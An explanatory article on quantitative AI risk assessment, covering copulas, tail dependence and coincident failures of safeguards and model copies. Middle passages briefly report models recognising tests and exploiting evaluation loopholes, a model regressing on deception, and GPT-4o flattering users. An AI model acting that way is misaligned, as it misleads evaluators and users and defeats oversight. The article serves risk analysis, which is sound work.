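# Modelling tail dependence between AI failure modes in quantitative risk assessment

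## What it means for AI failures to coincide

Quantitative risk assessment means numerically estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers have long used it for nuclear power stations and aircraft, and banks and insurers use it for their losses. Its use for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is recent and immature. Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. An assessor who ignores it can estimate the probability of each failure correctly and still be wrong about the worst cases by a factor of a hundred or more.

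An assessment starts from scenarios, each of which is a chain of events that leads from a hazard, such as a model's ability to write attack code, to a harm, such as stolen money. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply three quantities for each scenario: how often something sets off the chain, the probability that the chain then runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt an attack five times a year, that each attempt has three steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and that a completed attack costs its victims $10 million. On average, one of the 100 attempts each year succeeds, so the expected loss is $10 million a year.

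Nobody knows such inputs exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range around it, fit a probability distribution to the answers, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The assessor can use the resulting spread of possible losses to make claims such as "there is an X per cent probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages".

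Claims of that form concern the tail, the rare worst outcomes, where the way the program draws its inputs matters a great deal. If it draws each input separately, trials in which all of them come out badly at once are very rare. But one hidden circumstance, such as a model being more capable than anyone thought, might raise several inputs together, and separate draws would then leave out most of the trials that matter for assessing catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists capturing such interdependencies among the field's unsolved problems.

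### Probabilities taken singly and together

The marginal probability of a failure is its probability taken alone, whatever else happens. The joint probability of two failures is the probability that both happen. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the cases with failure A in which B happens too. One identity ties the three together:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. P(B given A) then equals P(B), and the joint probability is the product of the marginal probabilities. Assuming independence means calculating the joint probability this way. In the three-step attack above, multiplying gives the right answer if 0.2 is the probability of the second step *given that the first succeeded*, and 0.1 is the probability of the third given that the first two succeeded. The error arises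 when someone estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results.

Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases will fail together once in 10,000 cases if they are independent. If they always fail together, they do so once in 100 cases, and the second safeguard adds nothing. The marginal failure probabilities are the same in both situations, so testing each safeguard separately cannot show an operator which situation applies.

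Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly above-average values of one quantity are associated with above-average values of another. For two failures with the same marginal probability p and correlation r, the joint probability is p² + r × p × (1 − p). If p is 0.01 and r is 0.1, the joint probability is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. When failures are rare, p² is so small that even a weak correlation adds much more to the joint probability than p² does.

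The gap between independent and correlated failure widens with each added safeguard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these two rates, which differ by a factor of a billion.

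### Two cases

Coincidence matters for AI in two different settings. In the first, the missed-capability case, a developer tests a new model for a dangerous ability, the test fails to find it, and after release somebody uses that ability to do harm. The test's failure is a realistic worry because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The assessor wants the joint probability that the test misses the ability and somebody misuses it.

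In the second, the many-copies case, many copies of one model run in different places, and the same flaw makes them fail at the same time. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example in which several firms screen people with the same model, so if one firm wrongly rejects a person, all of them may. Trying another firm then protects that person far less than it would if the firms' errors were independent.

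In the many-copies case, the average number of failures does not show how likely the copies are to fail together. Suppose each of 100 copies has a probability of 0.01 of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one a day whether the copies fail independently or always together, because expected values add in the same way under any dependence. But the probability of more than ten failures on one day is below one in 100 million if the copies are independent, and one in 100 if they always fail together. If each failure does the same harm, an assessor who reports only the expected harm will rate the two situations as equal.

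### Where coincidence comes from

A common cause is a condition that makes several failures more likely at once, without any of them acting on the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software production in which one generative model writes the code, defends it and tests it. Any blind spot in the model is therefore present at every stage, and no stage is well placed to catch some defects. A group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) has the same problem if they all run on one underlying model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a single hostile prompt or unusual situation can make them all fail at once, and that their agreement may then be mistaken for reliability. The paper separates this shared weakness from conformity, in which agents influence one another as they interact.

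In a cascade, by contrast, one failure leads to the next. Risk management for frontier AI has so far followed an "if-then" pattern, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which an evaluation result that indicates a certain level of dangerous capability triggers a certain set of protections. OpenAI followed this pattern with its Astra model in 2026. In August, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, placed the model at the Critical level and reported significantly stronger protections as a result. A lower evaluation result would have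 removed that reason for strengthening them. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability therefore raises the probability that a later misuse succeeds, and an assessor who multiplies an average miss rate by an average rate of successful misuse will underestimate the probability that both failures occur.

An adversary can make failures coincide by searching for inputs that defeat several safeguards at once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages meant to extract passwords. Attackers use what they learn from their first 100 failed attempts in the 101st, so an assessment that treats attempts as independent understates the risk of an eventual breach. The same problem arises with two safeguards in a row. Suppose that one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both.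 That rate may be tolerable for random requests, but an attacker who can submit 10,000 varied requests has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, even by blind guessing, and can then reuse it. Once someone is searching, the share of ordinary requests that defeat both safeguards matters less than whether any such request exists and how hard it is to find.

Selection is the least intuitive source, because the link between the failures comes from the rule for releasing models. Suppose that one candidate model in ten has a dangerous capability, that the evaluation catches nine in ten of these and raises no false alarms, and that the developer holds back every model caught. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous. The developer holds back 90 of these and releases the other 910 candidates, including 10 dangerous models that the evaluation missed. The miss rate among dangerous released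 models is therefore 100 per cent, and the probability that a released model is both dangerous and missed is 1 in 91. An assessor who multiplied the share of released models that are dangerous, also 1 in 91, by the evaluation's general miss rate of 1 in 10 would get 1 in 910, which is ten times too low.

Developers sometimes hold a model back because of test results, but tests can also miss a failure. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reported that OpenAI cancelled the release after the model regressed on deception and on seeking authorisation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers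 felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals. The failure affected many copies of the model at once, though it was mild compared with the catastrophes that assessors worry about. The changed behaviour spread across ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and remained until the company began to roll the update back three days after completing it.

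The selection argument is strongest where a failed test stops a release. GPT-6 Astra's developer released it with a known dangerous capability, behind added protections, so a dangerous model can be on the market without its tests having missed anything. The argument therefore applies to dangerous models that a developer releases without such protections.

The sources can also compound. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, that trait can make many evaluations misleading at once (a common cause), get the model approved for release (selection) and leave stronger protections switched off (a cascade).

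### Failure as the crossing of a threshold

Failures are yes-or-no events, whereas most of the mathematics of extremes deals with quantities that vary by degree. To apply that mathematics, modellers assume that each failure depends on an unobserved severity and that the safeguard fails when the severity exceeds a threshold. For an evaluation, the severity might represent how hard a capability is to detect with the questions put to the model. For a deployed copy, it might represent how far an input departs from anything in the training data. The marginal probability of failure determines the threshold. If the severity is normally distributed, a failure rate of 1 in 100 puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Once the thresholds are set, the dependence between severities determines how often failures coincide.

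Suppose the severities behind the two safeguards follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Both cross the threshold together about 13 times in 10,000, which is 13 times as often as if they were independent. Yet the correlation between the failures themselves, scored as 0 or 1, is only about 0.12. Both figures describe the same pair of safeguards, so a reported correlation is of little use to a reader who does not know whether it is between severities or between failures.

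Correlation in ordinary conditions can be almost uninformative about extremes. For example, the two safeguards might fail independently on nearly all days, but once in 200 days, on average, a new method of attack defeats both. A rare event like this, which makes every component fail together, is called a common shock. If each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own about as often, its overall rate is still once in 100 days. The two then fail together slightly more than once in 200 days, some fifty times the independent rate. An analyst who records 100 days has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no shock, in which case the record will contain no evidence of the link.

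Two safeguards can also be strongly correlated while their extremes are independent. The strain on both may rise and fall with traffic, so their daily strain levels are highly correlated, while actual breakdowns come from unrelated bugs in two separate pieces of software.

In 1,000 days of records, only about ten lie beyond a once-in-100 threshold for each safeguard, and the rest describe days on which that safeguard held. More data from calm days make the estimate of calm-day behaviour more precise but do little to improve the estimate that matters, which is the probability that one safeguard's failure severity is extreme given that the other's is. Two models with the same marginal probabilities and the same correlation can give different values for this probability if they use different copulas, the functions that join marginal distributions into a joint one.

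## How copulas describe joint extremes

A copula describes how the percentiles of two or more quantities vary together. Suppose X is the number of points by which a test understates a model's dangerous capability, and Y is a year's losses from misuse of that model. The distribution function F₁(x) gives the probability that X is at most x. If F₁(30) is 0.75, a shortfall of 30 points is at the 75th percentile. F₂ does the same for Y. If both distributions are continuous, meaning that no single value has a probability above zero, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the distributions' shapes. Converting to percentiles therefore removes the features of each quantity's own distribution and leaves the dependence between the two. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that X is at or below its percentile u and Y is at or below its percentile v.

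The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution has such a description. If F(x, y) is the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y, Sklar's theorem states that some copula C satisfies

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

for all x and y. Only one copula does so if F₁ and F₂ are continuous, as Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2025) note in *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions*. The theorem also works in the other direction, since any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An assessor can therefore settle the marginal distributions first and choose the dependence afterwards, though the first step gives no guidance for the second.

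### From two marginals to a joint distribution

The simplest copula is C(u, v) = u × v, which makes X and Y independent. The Gaussian copula is the dependence found in a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, and an assessor can attach any marginal distributions to it. Suppose that the test's shortfall ranges evenly from 0 to 40 points, that losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million (small losses are common and larger ones ever rarer), and that ρ is 0.5. A simulation then produces one pair of values as follows:

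1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say 1.5 and 0.8.
2. Keep 1.5, and mix it into the other number: 0.5 × 1.5 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.8 = 1.44.
3. Convert both results to percentiles of the standard normal distribution, which gives 0.933 and 0.925.
4. Look up the values of X and Y at those percentiles: a shortfall of 37.3 points and a loss of $26 million.

Repeating the simulation thousands of times approximates the joint distribution. Taken alone, the shortfalls are still spread evenly from 0 to 40 and the losses still average $10 million, but large shortfalls now tend to come with large losses. To use a different copula, the assessor changes how the simulation generates the percentiles and keeps the last step the same.

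The probability that both quantities exceed high thresholds also follows from the copula. If the thresholds are at percentiles u and v, then

P(both exceed) = 1 − u − v + C(u, v)

With both thresholds at the 99th percentile, C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.9801 for the independence copula and 0.9813 for the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5. That small difference accounts for the thirteenfold rise in joint failures in the earlier example of normally distributed severities. Two copulas that look almost identical over most of their range can therefore give very different probabilities of joint extremes.

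Under any copula, the joint probability of two failures stays within the Fréchet bounds. If the failures have marginal probabilities p and q, their joint probability is at most the smaller of p and q, because every joint failure is also an instance of the rarer one. It is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that number is negative, because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed 1. For rare failures the lower bound is zero. If a test misses a capability with probability 0.3 and serious misuse has a probability of 0.02, the joint probability is between 0 and 0.02, and independence would make it 0.006. Assuming independence understates the joint probability by at most a factor of one divided by the larger marginal probability. That factor is 3.3 in this example, but it is 100 for two failures of 1 per cent each and 1,000 for two failures of 0.1 per cent each.

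### Tail dependence coefficients

The upper tail dependence coefficient is the limit, as u approaches 1, of the probability that Y exceeds its percentile u given that X exceeds its own percentile u. The lower coefficient is the limit, as u approaches 0, of the probability that Y is at or below its percentile u given that X is. In terms of the copula,

λ(upper) = limit of (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u) as u → 1

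λ(lower) = limit of C(u, u) / u as u → 0

Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. If the upper coefficient is 0.25, Y is also extreme in about a quarter of the cases where X is, however extreme the threshold. If it is zero, that share shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, and statisticians call X and Y asymptotically independent.

An assessor has to know which tail contains the harm. The Marshall–Olkin distribution, which according to Das and Fasen-Hartmann reliability theorists use for failing subsystems, shows why. In a simple case, one kind of shock destroys component A, another destroys component B and a third destroys both, all at the same average rate. Half of A's early failures then come from the shared shock, which also destroys B, so the lower tail-dependence coefficient of the two lifetimes is 0.5. The upper coefficient is zero because, if each component outlasts some distant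 date with probability p, both outlast it with probability p^1.5, which becomes negligible relative to p as p shrinks. An analyst who looked only at the upper coefficient would find no tail dependence, although half of each component's dangerous early failures coincide with the other's failure.

For the Gaussian copula, both coefficients are zero whenever ρ is below 1, as Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960. If two standard normal severities X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and X is exactly at a threshold t, then Y has a mean of 0.5t and a standard deviation of 0.87. To reach t as well, Y must exceed its mean by 0.5t, which is 0.58t standard deviations. The probability of this is 9 per cent at the once-in-100 threshold (t = 2.33) and 4 per cent at the once-in-1,000 threshold (t = 3.09). The gap between Y's mean and t grows with t while Y's standard deviation stays the same, so the probability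 falls to zero as t increases. For any ρ, the gap is t√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations, so a higher correlation delays the fall but does not prevent it.

The t copula comes from the bivariate t distribution. To simulate it, one draws two correlated normal numbers and divides both by the same random quantity. When that divisor happens to be close to zero, it throws both numbers far out at once. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, and a lower ν means more often. A very extreme X is now evidence that the divisor was small, in which case Y has a wider spread too. The distance that Y must cover and the spread of Y both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio settles at a fixed number. This gives the coefficient for either tail:

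λ = 2 · t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The factor of 2 appears because the region where both quantities are extreme has two edges, one where X equals the threshold and one where Y does.

With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the coefficient is 0.25. With ρ = 0 it is still 0.08, so two quantities can be uncorrelated but tail dependent. *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (Staudt, 2010) plots simulated data from the Gaussian and t copulas at zero correlation. The Gaussian points are independent, while the t points cluster in the corners where both values are extreme. As ν increases, the divisor varies less, so the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula and the coefficient goes to zero.

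The Gumbel and Clayton copulas each concentrate the dependence in one tail. Both have a single parameter θ, and a larger θ means stronger dependence. The Gumbel copula is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ ≥ 1

When u and v are equal, this reduces to u raised to the power 2^(1/θ). The probability that both quantities exceed u is then approximately (2 − 2^(1/θ)) × (1 − u) when u is close to 1, so the upper coefficient is 2 − 2^(1/θ). It is zero at θ = 1, where the quantities are independent, and 0.59 at θ = 2. The lower coefficient is zero.

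The Clayton copula is

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0

For the Clayton copula, dividing C(u, u) by u gives (2 − u^θ)^(−1/θ), which tends to 2^(−1/θ) as u goes to zero. This limit is the lower tail dependence coefficient, which is 0.71 at θ = 2. The upper coefficient is zero. If high severities are the dangerous ones, a modeller would have to reverse the copula by counting percentiles down from the top.

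### Two rare failures under five assumptions

The table gives the joint probability, in cases per million, of two failures with equal marginal probabilities. The copula joins the severities behind the failures.

| Assumption | Each failure has probability 1% | Each failure has probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet lower bound | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 100 | 1 |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | 1,290 | 54 |
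| t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 2,880 | 263 |
| Fréchet upper bound | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Reducing each safeguard's failure probability from 1 to 0.1 per cent makes joint failure 100 times rarer under independence, about 24 times rarer under the Gaussian copula and only 11 times rarer under the t copula. Joint failure is 2.2 times as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian when each safeguard's failure probability is 1 per cent, and 4.9 times as likely at 0.1 per cent. At 0.01 per cent it would be 11 times as likely. The gap widens because the probability that one safeguard has failed, given that the other has, falls faster under the Gaussian copula. Between failure probabilities of 1 and 0.1 per cent, it drops from 13 to 5 per cent under the Gaussian but only from 29 to 26 per cent under the t copula, where it is already close to its limit of 25 per cent.

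A coefficient of zero describes only the limit and is easy to over-interpret. The Gaussian copula is asymptotically independent, but it makes the joint failure 13 times as likely as independence does at 1 per cent, and 54 times as likely at 0.1 per cent. The tail order is a finer measure for such cases. Das and Fasen-Hartmann define it as the power κ for which the joint probability behaves roughly like p^κ when p is small. Tail-dependent pairs have κ = 1 and independent pairs have κ = 2. The Gaussian copula has κ = 2/(1 + ρ), or 1.33 in the table, which puts it in an intermediate class. At the probabilities in the table, moving from independence to either copula changes the answer far more than moving from the Gaussian copula to the t copula.

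### What linear correlation leaves out

Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn risk managers against relying on linear correlation. They accept it as a natural measure of dependence for elliptical distributions, which have elliptical contours of equal probability density and include the normal and multivariate t distributions. They show that several common beliefs about correlation are false outside this family.

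The marginal distributions and the correlation do not together determine the joint distribution, and the marginals can rule out some correlations between −1 and 1. Suppose that two kinds of loss are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions, and that the logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The highest correlation the losses can have is 0.67, when they rise together and one determines the other completely. The lowest is −0.09, when one falls as the other rises and again determines it completely. An expert who put the correlation at 0.8 would be describing something impossible, and an analyst who measured −0.09 might mistake perfect dependence for none.

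Value at Risk, one of the most common measures of risk, is also not always highest when correlation is highest. At the 95 per cent level, it is the smallest amount that a portfolio's losses exceed on no more than 5 days in 100. Suppose that each of two systems loses $1 million on 4 days in 100. If the bad days always coincide, the portfolio loses $2 million on 4 days in 100, and its Value at Risk is zero. If they never coincide, it loses $1 million on 8 days, and its Value at Risk is $1 million. Value at Risk is higher for the pair that never fails together because it ignores the size of the losses on the worst 5 days. An AI developer who used it to set safety targets could reduce measured risk by making failures coincide.

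Rank correlation removes some of these difficulties. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of observations in which X and Y move in the same direction, minus the share in which they move in opposite directions. It depends only on the copula, and outliers hardly affect it. In one of Staudt's examples, a single outlier reduces the linear correlation of an almost perfect relationship to 0.00, while Kendall's tau remains at 0.92. But tau gives no more information about the tails than linear correlation does. The Gaussian and t copulas in the table both have a tau of one third, but their joint probabilities at 0.1 per cent differ by a factor of almost five.

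### The dispute over choosing a copula

Copulas caught on quickly in finance and insurance. Mikosch, in *Copulas: Tales and Facts* (2005), reports that a Google search for the word returned 10,000 results in 2003 and 650,000 in September 2005, and suspects that the idea is "something like the emperor's new clothes". Mikosch grants that risk managers have a real problem, since financial data are far from normally distributed and different assets have different tails, but objects that copulas do not solve it. In Mikosch's view, analysts choose the popular families mostly for mathematical convenience, and "the rationale for their applications is murky". For instance, the theory of multivariate extremes gives rise to infinitely many copulas, and it is unclear why the Gumbel copula in particular should be the favourite.

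Mikosch also disputes the main advantage claimed for copulas, that they separate marginal distributions from dependence. Analysts commonly fit the marginal distributions first and use the result to fit the copula, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. Staudt, who defends copulas, found this effect in data on maize and soybean losses. When the tails of the marginal distributions were too thin, the fitted copulas understated how often the two crops fail together.

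Mikosch considers even the tail dependence coefficient a poor guide, because infinitely many joint distributions share any given value of it. The coefficient covers only pairs of quantities, and only cases where both exceed the same high percentile. It therefore misses cases where a test fails mildly while misuse is extreme, although a disaster may be more likely to happen that way.

In their reply, *Discussion of 'Copulas'*, De Vries and Zhou (2006) recall that most discussants agreed with Mikosch when the argument was first presented, at a conference in Gothenburg, and say they do not necessarily disagree. They use two examples from economics to defend separating the marginal distributions from the dependence structure, and argue that the problem at hand should motivate the choice of copula. Embrechts (2009), in *Copulas: A Personal View*, suggests "Demystifying the copula craze" as an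 alternative title for the article. *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (2011), published after the credit crisis had made the Gaussian copula notorious, describes a "calibration spree" among academics and financial engineers after copulas reached finance. The finding in its title rules out the Gaussian and t distributions for stock returns, the data that made them popular.

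Staudt blames modellers' assumptions rather than the mathematics, and offers a test on Texas insurance losses from 1986 to 2008. The risk measure, the average loss ratio in the worst 5 per cent of cases, was 1.30 with a Gaussian copula, 1.35 with a t copula that used the same correlations, and 1.50 with a t copula fitted through Kendall's tau. The most pessimistic model also fitted the data best, but this is weaker support than it appears, because 23 years of data contain about one year beyond the 95th percentile, so the quality of the fit mostly reflects ordinary years. The Gaussian copula and the t copula with the same correlations fitted equally well, so the data could not be used to choose between a model with tail dependence and one without.

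When the data are not enough to choose a copula, a known mechanism sometimes provides a reason to choose one. Mikosch asks in what practical situation anyone would choose an Archimedean copula, the family that includes Gumbel and Clayton. There is at least one such situation, in which a hidden quantity with a gamma distribution multiplies the failure rates of two otherwise independent components. Their joint survival probabilities then follow a Clayton copula. The t copula also has a mechanism, a shared divisor that enlarges every severity by the same factor. Mikosch finds this implausible for a portfolio of different assets. It is more plausible for copies of one model that face the same unusual input than for a test and a criminal group, which have little reason to become extreme by the same factor. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier,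 2025) proposes joining the stages of a workflow with copulas, and AI proposals like this also need a reason for the copula they use.

### Failures that either happen or do not

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous distributions. *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Nešlehová, 2007) examines the problems that arise with discrete distributions, of which yes-or-no events are the extreme case. Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. If success is scored as 0 and failure as 1, each safeguard's distribution function takes only the values 0, 0.99 and 1. All copulas have the same values where u or v is 0 or 1, so only C(0.99, 0.99) is informative. Copulas that share this value describe the two safeguards equally well, even if they differ elsewhere.

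The t copula in the table predicts 2,880 joint failures per million cases when each failure has a probability of 1 per cent. A Gaussian copula with ρ raised from 0.5 to 0.72 gives the same number, so pass-or-fail records at that threshold cannot show which copula is right, however many there are. If better engineering raised the thresholds until each safeguard failed only once in 1,000 cases, the Gaussian copula would predict about 180 joint failures per million and the t copula 263.

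For two yes-or-no AI failures at fixed thresholds, a copula adds no information beyond the two marginal probabilities and the joint probability. An assessor who can estimate the joint probability directly, from records or experts, does not need to choose a copula family. The copula matters when the assessor extrapolates to rarer failures, or when losses depend on how far a severity exceeds its threshold. In those cases it is an assumption about severities that nobody has observed, and a tail dependence coefficient reported for pass-or-fail data is a property of the assumed copula.

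Graded measurements would help. A tester could record how many attempts a model needed to defeat a safeguard, or how far it fell short of completing an attack, not just whether it succeeded. Das and Fasen-Hartmann point out that, for questions about tails, the distributions need to be continuous only beyond some fixed threshold. A developer could therefore score near misses and failures finely and leave harmless cases ungraded.

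### More than two quantities

Most of the families described so far are restrictive when there are more than two quantities. A Clayton or Gumbel copula in its basic form gives every pair the same dependence. A t copula allows each pair its own correlation but uses a single ν for all of them, so with ν = 4 even an uncorrelated pair has a tail dependence coefficient of 0.08.

Vine copulas build the joint distribution out of copulas for two quantities at a time. Aas, Czado and colleagues (2009) set out the method for statistical use in *Pair-Copula Constructions of Multiple Dependence*. To model the shortfall of a test (X), the losses from misuse (Y) and the AI model's true capability (Z), the modeller chooses one copula for X and Z, another for Y and Z, and a third for the dependence that remains between X and Y once Z is known. The joint density is the product of the three marginal densities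 and the three pair-copula densities. To simulate a case, the program draws Z, then X given Z, then Y given both.

Each pair of variables can have a copula from a different family. The modeller might use a t copula for capability and shortfall, a Gumbel copula for capability and losses, and independence for the remaining pair if capability accounts for the whole link between a missed warning and later harm. Assuming independence is a claim about causes, which an expert can dispute without knowing the formulas.

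This flexibility makes vines harder to specify. A vine for n quantities needs n(n − 1)/2 pair copulas, which is 45 for ten quantities, and the modeller also has to choose the order in which to link them. Modellers usually assume that a conditional copula stays the same whatever the value of the quantity it depends on. In the example above, this would mean that the remaining link between shortfall and losses is equally strong for weak and highly capable models, which is doubtful if developers test their most capable models differently. Mikosch's complaint about high dimensions also applies to vines: a copula only restates the original problem and does not provide the observations of joint extremes needed to make all 45 choices.

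## Why pairwise correlation does not settle whether many copies fail together

A developer who wants to know how often many copies of a model fail together will usually start with the pairwise error correlation, which is the correlation between the errors of two components, often averaged over all pairs. Ordinary test records are enough to estimate it. For catastrophes, the co-failure rate, which is the share of cases in which every member of a group fails, often matters more. The marginal failure probabilities and the correlation determine this rate exactly for two components, but leave it uncertain by many orders of magnitude for a thousand copies.

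### Inputs that are hard for every version

The basic theory comes from work on safety-critical software such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make such programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions and combining the versions' outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would together make a highly reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions can fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

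Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and let X be an input drawn at random from those the system meets in use. A single version fails with probability E[θ(X)], where E means the average over inputs. On one particular input x, separately written versions fail independently, so m of them all fail with probability θ(x)^m. Averaging over inputs gives

P(all m fail) = E[θ(X)^m] ≥ (E[θ(X)])^m

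The right-hand side follows from assuming independence. The left-hand side is larger because raising θ to a power shrinks small values far more than large ones, so the hardest inputs dominate the average. With two versions, the difference is the variance of θ(X). The two sides are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

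*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which no version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and the probability θ that a version fails on a given input lies between 0.1 and 0.7 on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if they failed independently. If the first version has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the second fails with probability 0.64.

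Extra versions therefore add less protection than independence would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no more than a tenth of versions fail on any one input. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Adding versions can even make a voting system worse, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on any input where more than half of all versions fail. Eckhardt and Lee invented these failure distributions because they lacked data, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 programs soon confirmed that separately written versions do not fail independently.

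### Copies of one model

The same algebra covers copies of one AI model if each run counts as a version. θ(x) is then the probability that a run on input x fails. Runs on the same input can differ because language models usually draw each word at random from a list of likely ones. If a developer switches this randomness off, identical copies give the same answer to the same input, so θ(x) is either 0 or 1. Then θ^m equals θ, and a thousand copies fail together exactly as often as one copy fails. At the other extreme, if random sampling makes a model fail 1 per cent of the time on every input, its copies fail independently.

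If both models have the same marginal failure probability p, what separates them is the source of the variation in their errors:

p(1 − p) = Var(θ(X)) + E[θ(X)(1 − θ(X))]

The first term on the right comes from differences between inputs and the second from random sampling. Dividing the first term by p(1 − p) gives the pairwise error correlation between two runs on the same input. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model, which would mean the choice of question accounted for four-fifths of the variation. A developer can estimate this share by running each input several times. Running 10,000 inputs once each gives the average of θ but no information about its spread.

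Copies in different hospitals seldom receive the same input at the same time, so x must stand for the conditions that all copies share on a given day, such as a faulty update or a newly published attack. θ(x) is then the probability that a copy fails under those conditions. The formula still holds if x includes everything the copies have in common and the copies do not influence one another. Agents that exchange messages do influence one another, so the formula can underestimate how often they all fail.

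### Versions made to differ

A buyer could also combine models that differ by design. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions from different development methods, A and B, each with its own θ:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose half of all requests involve numbers and half involve only text. Model A fails on 1.9 per cent of the numerical requests and 0.1 per cent of the others, and model B does the reverse, so both fail on 1 per cent of requests overall. Two runs of A fail together 181 times in a million, while A and B fail together only 19 times in a million. If their failures were independent, A and B would fail together 100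 times in a million.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. AI models trained on much the same text presumably also find many of the same inputs hard. Pairing A with B can still help when the covariance is positive, because the probability that both fail is never above the average of the probabilities for two copies of A and two copies of B. But if B is much less reliable than A, two copies of A can be better. In systems where two of three versions must work, diversity can be harmful even when all the methods are equally reliable.

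### The same pairs, but different groups

Suppose each of many copies fails with probability α = 0.01 and the pairwise error correlation is about 0.10, which most people would call weak. Two simple models fit these values equally well.

In the common-shock model, a shock occurs with probability π and defeats every copy. Otherwise each copy fails independently with probability α₀. The co-failure rate of m copies is

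β(m) = π + (1 − π) × α₀^m

With π = 0.001, α₀ has to be 0.00901 to give the right marginal probability. Two copies then fail together with probability 0.00108. For ten copies the second term is negligible, so β is 0.001, and it is the same for 1,000 copies.

In a one-factor model, all components share one hidden variable and are otherwise independent. The Gaussian version gives copy i the severity

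S_i = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i

where Z is the shared variable, ε_i belongs to that copy alone, and all of them are independent standard normal numbers. The copy fails if S_i exceeds 2.33. Once Z has taken the value z, each copy fails independently with probability

p(z) = Φ((√ρ × z − 2.33) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The co-failure rate is the average of p(Z)^m over all values of Z. Setting ρ to 0.45 gives the same probability of 0.00108 for two copies as the shock model does. The table compares the two models for larger groups.

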